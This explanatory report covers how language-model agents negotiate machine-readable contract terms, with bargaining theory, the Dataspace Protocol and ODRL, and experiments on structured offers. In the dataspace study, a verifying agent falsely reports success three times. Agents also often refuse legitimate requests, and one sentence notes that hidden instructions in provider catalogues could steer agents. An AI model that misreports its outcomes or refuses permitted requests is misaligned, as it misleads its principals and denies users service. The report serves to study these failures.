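# How Language-Model Agents Negotiate Machine-Readable Terms, and How Reliably They Reach Agreement

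## What does it mean for software agents to negotiate terms written as data?

In automated negotiation, two programs, called agents, exchange proposals for a contract until both accept the same one or the talks end without a deal. Each agent acts for a person or firm, called its principal. Researchers have built such agents since the 1990s, at first from hand-written rules. The newer ones run on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

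An agent can bargain in ordinary prose or over terms written as data, meaning labelled values that another program can read and check. A term is one item the parties have to settle, together with the values it may take. For example, an order for machine parts might have three terms: price per unit, delivery time (7 or 30 days) and warranty length (12 or 24 months). An offer proposes a value for every term, such as $108, 7 days and 12 months. The other side can accept the offer as it stands or reply with a new one, called a counterproposal.

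If the price in the parts order can be any whole-dollar amount from $80 to $130, there are 51 × 2 × 2 = 204 possible contracts. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, describe negotiation as a search through a space like this one. Each agent starts with a set of contracts it would accept and a way to rate them. The search ends when the agents find a contract in both sets or when the rules end the negotiation. A few lines of code can confirm that an offer is one of the 204, but whether it is good for the principal depends on what the terms are worth to each side.

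### What the parts order is worth

The buyer values a unit with 30-day delivery and a 12-month warranty at $110. Delivery in 7 days adds $12 to that value, and a 24-month warranty adds $4. The same unit costs the seller $90. The 7-day delivery adds $5 to that cost, and the longer warranty adds $9.

A side's limit is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Economists call this the reservation value, and *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) defines that term in much the same way. For the basic package, the seller's limit is $90 and the buyer's is $110. The bargaining range is the set of prices that both sides prefer to no deal. The surplus is the gap between the two limits, which is how much more the deal is worth to both sides together than no deal.

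| Package | Delivery | Warranty | Bargaining range | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 days | 12 months | $90 to $110 | $20 |
| Fast delivery | 7 days | 12 months | $95 to $122 | $27 |
| Long warranty | 30 days | 24 months | $99 to $114 | $15 |
| Both | 7 days | 24 months | $104 to $126 | $22 |

With the basic package, each side gains $10 at a price of $100. At $105, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $5. Changing the price only shifts money between the buyer and the seller, so their total gain is $20 whatever price the agents agree on.

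Delivery and warranty are different because they change the total gain. Fast delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $12 to the buyer, so it adds $7. The longer warranty costs the seller $9 and is worth only $4 to the buyer, so it reduces the total by $5. Suppose the agents settle on fast delivery and the short warranty at $108, which gives the buyer a gain of $14 and the seller $13. If the buyer's agent then wins a 24-month warranty at the same price, the buyer's gain rises to $18 and the seller's falls to $4. The buyer's agent should have asked for $5 off the price instead. At $103 with the short warranty, the buyer gains $19 and the seller $8, so both are better off than with the longer warranty at $108.

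A contract is efficient if no change to it would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the parts order, every efficient contract has 7-day delivery and a 12-month warranty, so the efficient contracts differ only in price. Two agents that negotiate only the price and settle on the basic package at $100 have reached a fair agreement, but they have missed $7 of value that they could have shared.

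The arithmetic is this simple because the payoffs are added together, so fast delivery is worth $12 whatever the warranty. Much of the literature makes the same simplification, including *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020). Real contracts are often more complicated. For instance, a buyer with a reliable spare machine might care less about both delivery and warranty.

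### How the exchange runs

Most of this research uses alternating offers. One agent makes an offer, and the other can accept it as the contract, make a counteroffer and pass the turn back, or exit without a contract. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) describes this procedure on GENIUS, a research platform for negotiating agents, with a 60-second deadline. Other experiments cap the number of rounds. If neither agent accepts before the deadline, the result is the same as an exit, and both sides usually score zero.

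Some versions add further rules. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language-model agents on price bargaining, requires each agent to keep its offers within public price bounds and never take back a concession.

The negotiation over the parts order might go like this. The seller opens at $118 with fast delivery and the short warranty, which would gain the seller $23 and the buyer $4. The buyer counters with $98 and 30-day delivery, which would gain the buyer $12 and the seller $8. The seller then offers $108 with fast delivery, and the buyer accepts, gaining $14. Both are better off than they would have been under the buyer's counterproposal.

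The seller had to guess what the buyer wanted. Jennings and colleagues point out that if agents could only accept or reject offers, a proposer would learn nothing about why an offer failed or how to change it. A counterproposal helps, but the recipient still has to infer the preferences behind it. An offer of $98 with 30-day delivery might come from a buyer who has no use for fast delivery, or from one who wants it but assumed it would be expensive.

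What would perfectly rational bargainers do under these rules? Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the case of two players dividing a pie of known size when delay is costly. Let d₁ be the fraction of its value that a share keeps for the opening player after one round of delay, and d₂ the same for the responder. The opening player's share is then

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

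If both fractions are 0.9, the opener gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. The $27 surplus from fast delivery is then split into $14.21 for the opener and $12.79 for the responder. If the responder is less patient and d₂ falls to 0.8, the opener's share rises to 71%. In this solution, the opener works out what the responder would settle for and offers exactly that, and the responder accepts without haggling. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses Rubinstein's result as the theoretical basis for one of its benchmarks for language-model agents.

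### Why a good deal can still fail

Unlike Rubinstein's players, the agents in the parts order do not know everything about each other. The seller's agent does not know that the buyer would pay up to $122 for fast delivery, and the buyer's agent has good reason to hide this, because a seller who knew it would naturally ask for $121. So each side pretends that its limit is tighter than it is, and if both exaggerate too much, they miss a deal that both wanted.

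Better rules cannot get rid of this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. Either side may refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises the trade. They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure will lead rational, self-interested players to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

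They also worked out the size of the loss in a simple case. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same interval, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the interval's width. In one game that achieves this, both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher.

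Suppose the agents play that game over the parts order, with only the basic package for sale, and each thinks the other's limit could be anywhere from $50 to $150. By the formulas in the paper, a seller with a limit of $90 asks for $101.67 and a buyer with a limit of $110 bids $98.33. The ask exceeds the bid by $3.34, so there is no deal and the agents lose $20 of surplus. If the fast-delivery package had been the one for sale, the seller would have asked $105, the buyer would have bid $106.33, and they would have made a deal. Over all possible pairs of limits, 44% of the deals worth making fail. The failed deals are the ones with the least surplus, so the loss is only about 16% of the available surplus.

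The theorem assumes that valuations could lie anywhere in a range and that the players are strategic. If the seller's cost is instead either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. Two agents that always reported their limits truthfully would also find every worthwhile deal. But a truthful agent facing a shrewder one could give up nearly the whole surplus, which its principal presumably would not want.

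People also fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated that in alternating-offer bargaining on eBay, 37% of negotiations for the median product fail even though the buyer values the good more than the seller does. An agent that misses some good deals is therefore not obviously worse than the person it replaces.

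### Four things "reliable" could mean

At its simplest, it means that the agents reach a deal when a good one exists. The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, measures this if every negotiation in the test has a possible contract that suits both sides.

Sometimes no such contract exists, and then a reliable agent makes no deal. If the seller's basic cost rises from $90 to $118, all four bargaining ranges are empty, including the one for fast delivery, where the seller now needs $123 and the buyer will pay at most $122. Researchers include no-deal cases in their tests because an agent that agrees to everything would otherwise appear perfectly reliable. To recognise these cases, an agent has to check every package. With a basic cost of $115, no price works for the basic package, but fast delivery still works at any price from $120 to $122, so an agent that looked only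 at the basic package would miss a small deal.

Reliability can also mean that the deals are good. A deal is better for the principal when the agent gets more of the surplus, and better for the two sides together when the contract is efficient. Zhang and colleagues express an agent's average share of the surplus as the rate at which it closes feasible deals multiplied by its average share in the deals it closes. An agent that closes 95% of feasible deals and takes 40% of the surplus in each averages 38%. A tougher agent that closes only 70% but takes 60% does better, at 42%.

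Early experiments with people showed this trade-off. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide up books, hats and balls with a human partner, where each side had its own hidden values for the items. A network that only imitated human dialogues reached agreement 76.5% of the time and scored 6.2 out of 10 in its deals. A second version, which had also practised against a copy of the imitator and simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing its words, scored 8.0 in its deals but reached agreement only 57.2% of the time. When failed negotiations counted as zero, the two scored almost the same, at 4.7 and 4.6. The second network's deals were more often efficient, at 82.4% against 66.2%. Which network is more reliable depends on whether reliability means reaching agreement often or making good deals.

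Finally, both sides have to hold the same record of the deal and keep to it. In Lewis and colleagues' scoring, each side separately wrote down what it thought the agreement was, and both got nothing if the two versions conflicted. In the parts order, suppose the buyer's record shows $108 with 7-day delivery and the seller's shows $108 with 30-day delivery. The buyer expects a gain of $14 but gets $2. Terms written as data make this kind of mix-up easier to prevent, since a program can compare the two records field by field. Matching records don't ensure that the parts arrive on time, so a contract may also need a contingency clause, a term that states what happens if a particular event occurs, such as a late delivery.

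### From price curves to language models

The early agents were simple. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) described a web marketplace at the MIT Media Lab where a seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it to the minimum along a curve the seller chose. The goods were already described as data, in feature-value pairs, but the agents bargained only over price.

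That October about 200 people used a version of the system for six hours at a symposium, trading mugs, cameras and chocolates for toy money. Offers and acceptances were binding. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that they had simplified the agents beforehand, because early testers seemed uneasy about letting a hard-to-predict program make a purchase for them. The researchers suspected that what users would accept would limit the sophistication of such agents more than the state of AI would.

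Researchers later developed better rules for when and how far to concede, and from 2010 they tested them against each other in an annual tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tournament began with 7 participants and has since had more than 850 in total. In its supply-chain league, which is much like the parts order, simulated factories negotiate price and quantity, and in one track delivery dates as well, and they pay penalties if they break a contract. In 2025, for the second year running, the league's winners relied on rules of thumb suited to the market rather than on elaborate models of their opponents.

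Other researchers tried to teach agents to negotiate using human conversations. Lewis and colleagues began this work in 2017 with 5,808 dialogues between people. Networks trained to imitate the dialogues wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues added the practice and the simulated conversations. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) found the same problem with 6,682 dialogues about second-hand goods. It addressed this by having one component choose the move, such as a new price, and another put it into words.

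General language models need no special training to negotiate. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. In the run that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No one approved the deals along the way. The agents haggled in plain English with no set procedure, so the experiment was far removed from the competition's tidy contracts.

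Other recent systems use a language model within the older negotiation protocols. In *LLM-X* (2026), agents can take turns under a deadline and send each counterproposal as a structured message with fields for the proposed terms, how long the offer stands and the conditions for accepting it. The system checks every message against a fixed template.

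## What does a machine-readable offer contain, and does a fixed format help agents agree?

In JSON, a common text format for data, the seller's second offer in the sample exchange over the parts order could look like this:

```json
{
  "negotiation_id": "parts-0417",
  "offer_id": "seller-2",
  "turn": 3,
  "terms": {
    "price_per_unit_usd": 108,
    "delivery_days": 7,
    "warranty_months": 12
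  },
  "expires": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z"
}
```

When the buyer accepts "seller-2", nobody can mistake that for acceptance of the earlier $118 offer. The turn number keeps the messages in order, and the expiry time limits how long the buyer can hold the offer while looking for a better one. Messages in LLM-X, the system described above, have similar fields.

A program can check much of an offer against a schema, which lists the fields a message must have and the values each may take. It can confirm that every term is present with an allowed value, that it is the seller's turn, and that the offer has not expired. If the buyer's program also has the buyer's valuations, it can stop the agent from accepting an offer past the buyer's limit. The seller's side can't run this check because those valuations are private.

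The program can't check whether the seller is able to ship in 7 days or whether the agent wrote what it meant. If the seller's model types 30 instead of 7, the offer still passes every check, and the buyer probably turns it down. Two agents can also read the same label differently. One might count the 7 days from the order and the other from the day the parts leave the factory, or each might expect the other to pay for freight. A schema covers only the questions its designer thought of, so two agents could hold identical records and still end up in a dispute.

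### How the Dataspace Protocol runs a negotiation

Companies already make some contracts this way. A dataspace is a network in which organisations share data with each other on agreed conditions. The Dataspace Protocol is the set of rules that their software follows to find a dataset, agree a contract and start the transfer. It began at the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA). In IDSA's *Specification*, a provider has the data, a consumer wants it, and each message moves the negotiation into a named state. If the parts order ran under these rules, with the seller as provider and the buyer as consumer, it would go like this:

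| Sender | Message | Content | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Offer | $118, 7 days, 12 months | OFFERED |
| Buyer | Request | $98, 30 days, 12 months | REQUESTED |
| Seller | Offer | $108, 7 days, 12 months | OFFERED |
| Buyer | Event: accepted | Accepts the latest offer | ACCEPTED |
| Seller | Agreement | The complete contract | AGREED |
| Buyer | Verification | Confirms the contract | VERIFIED |
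| Seller | Event: finalized | Closes the negotiation | FINALIZED |

Either side can answer the other's latest message with a counterproposal, which the consumer sends as a request and the provider as an offer, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. The provider can also agree to the consumer's request as it stands and send the agreement straight away. Until the contract is final, either side can end the negotiation without giving a reason, which puts it in a seventh state, TERMINATED.

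After the consumer accepts, the provider still has to send the agreement before the deal closes. IDSA's *Contract Negotiation* explains that the provider always signs last because it offers the data. In the alternating offers described earlier, by contrast, acceptance makes the contract. A provider could exploit this difference. Once the consumer has accepted $108, the provider knows that the consumer will pay at least that much, so it could terminate the negotiation and open a new one at $115. The rules do not prevent this, so the consumer's agent would need to remember the provider's past behavior.

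Each side keeps its own record of the negotiation's state, and the specification requires the two records to match. If they don't, the negotiation terminates and the parties have to start again. To avoid this, a system saves a change of state only after the other side acknowledges the message, according to Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Control Plane*, the documentation for an open-source implementation. Otherwise, the system undoes the change and sends the message again.

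If the seller sends the agreement and the buyer's acknowledgement gets lost, the buyer has recorded AGREED but the seller hasn't. The seller's system then resends the message. The buyer's system recognises the identifier, discards the duplicate and sends a second acknowledgement, after which the two records match. A message that attempts a state change the protocol doesn't allow, such as a buyer declaring the contract final, gets an error in reply. IDSA's *Binding*, which covers the use of the protocol over the web, assigns this error the standard code for a bad request.

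These precautions keep the two records identical, but they can't ensure that the records match what an agent believes or tells its principal. If the buyer's agent accepts 30-day delivery and then reports 7-day delivery, both records correctly show 30 days and the protocol detects no error. When agents also exchange messages in ordinary prose, this kind of error is probably more likely than a mismatch between the records.

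The protocol is fairly settled. IDSA managed it up to version 2024-1, then a working group at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took over. Eclipse Foundation's *Dataspace Protocol* describes version 2025-1 as stable, and the foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol* lists a first release in July 2025 and another dated 10 September 2026. The table above follows IDSA's text, but ASCS's *EVES-005*, a specification that builds on the Eclipse version, names the same seven states. IDSA's *Standardization is shaping the future of data spaces* (2026) reported in September that the protocol was at the ballot stage as a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 26450, and would likely be published late in the year.

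Companies can negotiate terms within the system or outside it. IDSA's description of the process allows for software that negotiates automatically within a set range, for example by using an AI service. Catena-X's *How To Conclude Data Exchange Contracts*, a guide for members of the car industry's dataspace, also lets companies make a separate two-party contract outside the system and refer to it in the machine-readable policy. A program can then detect that the separate contract exists, but it can't check its contents.

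### Can models write the terms?

The Dataspace Protocol governs who sends what and when. The terms are written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which became a recommendation of the web standards body W3C in February 2018. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues, 2025) gives a short introduction to it. An ODRL policy is a set of rules about a dataset or other asset, and each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. For example, one policy could contain two rules, a permission to display a painting in Germany and a prohibition on displaying it in the United States.

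Rules can have constraints, and each constraint has three parts. For example, a policy that lets a company use a dataset until the end of 2023 would contain a permission with the constraint "date", "no later than", "31 December 2023". A price can be written as a duty to pay. The policy also has a type, such as an offer, which comes from one party, or an agreement, which binds two. An accepted offer can therefore become a contract with few changes.

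ODRL policies are easy to get wrong. The sample agreement in the Eclipse Dataspace Components documentation uses the label "operand" where ODRL requires "operator". People who work with the language every day wrote that example, and a validation program would have caught the mistake. Someone who just wants to share a dataset on sensible terms is unlikely to write a correct policy by hand, so researchers have tried having language models write it.

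Mustafa and colleagues wrote 12 short instructions based on a German project for sharing cultural data. One gave three named subscribers access to a theatre's showtimes, in Germany only, until 10 May 2025. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o translate each instruction into ODRL. Given only ODRL's formal definition, the models put values in the wrong slots and invented labels such as "location". A plain-language guide with examples helped, and so did a second pass in which the model checked its work against a list of 16 or 17 correction rules. The best reported accuracy was 91.95%, on a single case. (The paper prints the calculation as 217/336, which is 64.6%, but 217/236 gives the reported figure, so the denominator is probably a typo.) Each case ran only once per model and method, so these results are preliminary.

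Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) later ran a larger test in *AgentODRL*. They built 770 cases by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on 70 originals, and they scored the translations separately for form and meaning. The form score falls with each violation of the ODRL standard that a validation program finds. For the meaning score, one language model listed every point in the original instruction, and two others judged how well the policy captured each one.

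The full system added a checklist and a validation program to a basic prompt. A small model, trained for the purpose, wrote the checklist of what the policy had to include, and the main model compared its draft with it. The validation program then reported any format errors, and the main model could revise its draft up to eight times.

| Model | Form, basic prompt | Form, full system | Meaning, basic prompt | Meaning, full system |
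|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 99.9% | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.4% | 99.4% | 86.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.8% | 92.0% | 50.5% | 72.4% |

The most worrying result is in the bottom row, where the smallest model's policies with the full system were 92% correct in form but missed or distorted more than a quarter of the meaning. Software that checked only the form would miss most of these errors. Models had the most trouble with instructions in which some clauses depended on others, as they often do in laws and formal contracts. On these instructions, the smallest model scored 34.9% for meaning with the basic prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored 76.2%. The full system raised these scores to 61.5% and 96.4%.

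The two studies differ on whether a validator's error messages help. Mustafa and colleagues thought the messages alone would not guide a model to a correct policy. In the later study, adding the validation loop raised GPT-4.1's form score from 93.5% to 99.9%. Newer models may be better at using the messages.

If a score of 97.9% means that about one point in 50 goes wrong, and the errors are independent, a contract with ten points would contain a mistake about one time in five. The score may also overstate the system's accuracy, because Zhong and colleagues trained the checklist model on examples made in the same way as the test cases and used language models as judges. But GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and current models are much stronger, so the error rate today is probably lower.

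### Agents that make dataspace contracts

Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues went further in *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (October 2026) and had agents conclude the contracts. They set up a dataspace with one consumer and three providers, whose catalogues held 30 datasets in all. The agents ran on Magistral-Small-2509, an open-weight model from Mistral. Given a request in plain English, the agents compared the providers' ODRL policies with the user's location, budget, purpose and type of organisation. They then picked a dataset and had the ordinary dataspace software carry out the Dataspace Protocol exchange.

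The agents chose among fixed offers instead of bargaining, and Grunewald and colleagues report no counterproposals. Their 88.7% success rate across 600 runs therefore isn't comparable to an agreement rate in a negotiation. A run succeeded if the agents contracted with the right provider and finished the job the user wanted done with the data, or if they correctly refused when no provider qualified.

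Technically worded requests succeeded 98% of the time, but casually worded ones only 72%. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because the script that answered the agents' follow-up questions was sometimes too vague. Most wrong decisions were refusals of legitimate requests. In one run, though, the agents chose a much more expensive provider when a cheaper one also met every condition. That contract was valid and broke no policy, but it was a bad deal for the user, which a format check can't detect.

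Another 600 runs varied only the consumer's location. In 330 of them, the agents should have obtained nothing, and in all 330 they obtained nothing. But in three of these runs, a second agent assigned to verify the results reported that the request had succeeded, although the logs showed no contract and no data. The logs were right because the provider's software had checked the consumer's signed credentials without using a language model. Grunewald and colleagues conclude that a rule-based program should take over the verification.

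They also assumed that everyone was honest. Their agents read the descriptions in a provider's catalogue as ordinary text, so a malicious provider could hide instructions there. A strict format for the terms doesn't help much against this if the same message also has a free-text field.

### What other standards supply

Several other standards cover part of what two negotiating agents need. The oldest is Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980 for dividing work among computers. A manager announces a task, contractors send bids, and the manager awards the contract to one of them. Each contractor bids once, so there are no counterproposals. In 2002 the agent-standards body FIPA adopted a version of Contract Net, along with an iterated version in which contractors can improve their bids over several rounds. Only the manager can start a new round, by turning down the bids and issuing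 a revised call.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a much newer protocol for carrying messages between agents, which Google announced in April 2025. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that the Linux Foundation now hosts it, that it has reached version 1.0, and that more than 150 organisations have adopted it. Agents can send any number of messages within a task, so they can make successive counterproposals. But A2A doesn't define what an offer is and provides no way to check whether one is sensible, so two agents could use it correctly and still agree on a price that neither principal would accept.

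The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, deals with authority to spend. The user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions, so a merchant can check that the user approved the purchase. AP2 applies once there is something to pay for, and it has no rounds of counterproposals of its own. For the parts order, a mandate could cap the price at $122 for fast delivery, though the buyer would not want the seller to see that figure.

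MyTerms is the nickname of IEEE 7012, a published standard for personal privacy terms. Under the standard, a person's software presents terms chosen from a public list of standard agreements, and the website's software responds. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the website presents the terms. Because the agreements are ready-made, the two sides do not negotiate individual clauses.

Of these, only the Dataspace Protocol both defines an offer and lets each side make counteroffers. Developers who want agents to haggle over parts have to write their own schema and send it over a protocol like A2A.

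### Testing whether the format helps

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao of the University of Oxford describe a design in which an offer contains a task identifier, a turn number, the share of each item that the sender wants for itself and the number of the final turn. An acceptance has to name the offer it accepts, and an agent that walks away has to give a reason code.

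A checking program sits between the two agents. If a message breaks a rule, the program sends it back with an error. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the program passes it along and flags it for the researchers. The turn number must go up by one each time, and the deadline can't change.

Two further rules are strange. One requires an agent to give a reason if it offers itself a worse deal two turns in a row, but such offers are ordinary concessions. The price benchmark from Zhang and colleagues has nearly the opposite rule, which forbids agents from taking back a concession. The second strange rule is that, for each item, the shares in the two agents' latest offers can't add up to more than 100%. Read literally, this would prevent ordinary disagreement, because if one agent asked for 80% of an item, the other could ask for no more than 20%. The paper doesn't report how often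 the checker intervened, so it's hard to know how these rules affected the negotiations.

The task has two terms, the division of 100 units of A and the division of 100 units of B. In the basic version, one agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the reverse preferences. If each agent takes all of the item it prefers, each gets 200 points, and their total of 400 is the highest possible. An even split of both items gives a total of 300, or 75% efficiency. The worst possible division gives a total of 200, so any agreement is at least 50% efficient.

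Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations in each of three conditions: free text, the fixed format without the checker, and the fixed format with it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, two open-weight models from Meta that are small and old by current standards. Both agents in each negotiation ran on the same model.

| Model | Condition | Deals found | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
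|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checker | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checker | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

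In these trials, structured protocols did "push negotiation success to 100%", as the paper's abstract says, but free text was already close, and closer than the table suggests. The researchers checked whether free-text negotiations had succeeded with a program that searched the messages for particular words and patterns. An early version put Llama 3.1's success rate at 70%. After they fixed the program and ran the trials again, the rate was 90%, and they then read the three remaining failures themselves.

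Two of the three failures were real agreements. In one, an agent wrote that 60 units of A and 40 of B was "the agreed-upon allocation" but left out the word "ACCEPT", which the program required. In the other, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the numbers instead of on its own line. The third was a real failure by the model, because the agent made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. So the agents had agreed in 29 of 30 cases. The paper doesn't describe checking Scout's two failures in this way, and one or both may have been agreements too.

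A gap of 28 against 30 proves very little, because a difference at least that large would turn up about half the time even if the format had no effect (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.49). For Llama 3.1, the uncorrected 27 against 30 gives p ≈ 0.24, and the corrected count of 29 leaves a difference of only one trial. A perfect score in 30 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Pooling all the trials gives stronger evidence for the format, with 3 failures in 60 free-text trials against none in 120 with the format (p ≈ 0.04). But two of those three failures are from Scout and may not be failures.

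The evidence is stronger for the quality of the deals. Scout's average efficiency rose from 76.1% to 83.5% with the fixed format, and a t-test on the published figures gives about a 1 in 1,000 probability of a difference that large arising by chance. In the basic version of the task, the increase is roughly a third of the extra value available beyond an even split. Having to fill in a separate share for each item may have led Scout to treat the items differently. Llama 3.1's deals were worth about as much as an even split with or without the format, and the small rise with the checker could easily be due to chance.

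Albayaydh and Zhao regard the checker's effect on consistency as their most robust finding, because the spread of outcomes shrank for both models. It fell from 15.2 points to 8.3 for Llama 3.1, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for Scout, a difference that chance could easily produce in 30 trials. The effect is therefore clear only for Llama 3.1, and part of it offset a problem the format had caused, since without the checker that model's results were more erratic in the format than in free text.

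A fixed format reliably makes the outcome readable. When an acceptance has to carry the identifier of an earlier offer, a program can detect an agent accepting its own new proposal, and nobody has to guess whether "ACCEPT" at the end of a line counts. Albayaydh and Zhao also point to work on training models for two-party trade, where separating binding offers from chat made it easier to calculate each deal's value. This helps researchers as much as it helps the agents. A study that compares free text with a fixed format can easily end up measuring the performance of its own text parser, as this one nearly did.

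The same problem came up in their second experiment, an auction with three bidders who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so each bidder's best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. In a first run, the program read the first number in each reply as the bid, but the bid came last, which made Scout look less truthful than it was. With this corrected, Scout's winning bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1's did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The highest-value bidder still won every auction with both models, so the difference in bidding did not show in who won.

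In a third experiment, the format didn't help. Three agents, each with its own private costs, had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks among themselves, with strict instructions to reply in JSON. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, with an assignment that was only 52.2% efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the problem was too hard for such a small model, but they couldn't check because they hadn't saved the transcripts.

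## How does a language model produce its next counterproposal?

An ordinary program runs the negotiation and calls the model once per turn. The program sends a prompt, the model returns text, and the program extracts an offer from that text and passes it to the other side. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so each prompt has to contain everything about the negotiation so far that should affect the model's reply.

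Here is a longer negotiation over the parts order. Neither agent can see the other's gains.

| Turn | Sender | Offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | $96, 7 days, 24 months | $30 | −$8 |
| 2 | Seller | $120, 30 days, 12 months | −$10 | $30 |
| 3 | Buyer | $102, 7 days, 24 months | $24 | −$2 |
| 4 | Seller | $112, 7 days, 12 months | $10 | $17 |
| 5 | Buyer | $107, 7 days, 12 months | $15 | $12 |

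The seller accepts the fifth offer, so the two sides share the full $27 available from fast delivery.

The buyer opens by asking for both extras at a low price, which gives the seller no clue about which one matters more. The seller removes both and asks for $120, which suggests that the extras cost it something. At turn 3 the buyer raises its price by $6 but keeps both extras, so the seller can guess that the buyer wants at least one of them. The seller reveals the most at turn 4, when it adds fast delivery and cuts its price by $8, which it would be unlikely to do if fast delivery cost it much. It still leaves out the long warranty. The buyer responds by giving up the warranty and raising its price by another $5. Giving up the warranty costs the buyer $4 and saves the seller $9, so the seller's gain rises by $14 while the buyer's falls by only $9. These inferences are guesses, because either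 side could be bluffing.

### One turn, step by step

In the experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each turn's prompt contains the whole conversation, the latest offer as data, any information about what the terms are worth to the agent, and an instruction that depends on the turn number. The agent is instructed to explore early on and, from turn 31, to accept any offer better than its limit. Zhang and colleagues also put hard rules in the prompt, such as never accepting a price past the limit and choosing exactly one action: offer, accept or reject.

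The negotiation history can get lost at this point. If the program trims old messages to save space, the agent might bid $100 after already bidding $102, because the earlier bid is no longer in its input. Older models lost track even when their input included the earlier messages. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, had models haggle over 930 Amazon products. The buyer's limit was 80% of the product's highest recorded price, and the seller's limit was the lowest recorded price. When a buyer bid $800 for a drone, Baichuan2-13B, acting as the seller, replied that this was a bit low and asked for $95.

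Next, the agent has to work out what the offer is worth. For $112 with fast delivery, the gain is 110 + 12 − 112 = $10. This is easy arithmetic, but models from 2023 often got such comparisons wrong. In the same test, Llama-2-70B was buying a monitor with a limit of $323.99 and opened at $350. The seller, GPT-3.5, had a cost of $237.99 but treated $350 as below cost. The bids climbed to $385 before the seller quit. Every bid would have given the seller a large profit and the buyer a loss. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but code makes none, so it is better to calculate the gain in code and put it in the prompt.

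The agent then accepts, makes a counterproposal or leaves. If it accepts, the buyer gains $10 for certain. If it asks for $107 and the seller agrees, the buyer gains $15. If a refusal would end the negotiation, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of agreement is above two thirds. A refusal usually brings another offer, so the required chance is lower, although it rises as the deadline approaches. Leaving makes sense if the agent has checked all four packages and expects none of them to work.

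An agent can have all the information it needs and still choose badly. Zhang and colleagues told two models their simulated opponent's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. The best move was then to offer terms just inside that limit. With this information, GPT-5's average share of the surplus rose from 52% to 97%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 21% to 18%, even though its own reported estimates of the opponent were almost perfect.

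If the agent makes a counterproposal, it has to decide which terms to change. Suppose the buyer's agent wants a gain of $15. It can get that from any of four contracts:

| Package | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $95 | $15 | $5 |
| Fast delivery | $107 | $15 | $12 |
| Long warranty | $99 | $15 | $0 |
| Both | $111 | $15 | $7 |

These packages are all worth the same to the buyer, but their value to the seller varies a lot. A good agent therefore decides how much gain to ask for, then looks for the package that the other side is most likely to prefer. It can't see the last column, so it has to rely on hints like the one at turn 4.

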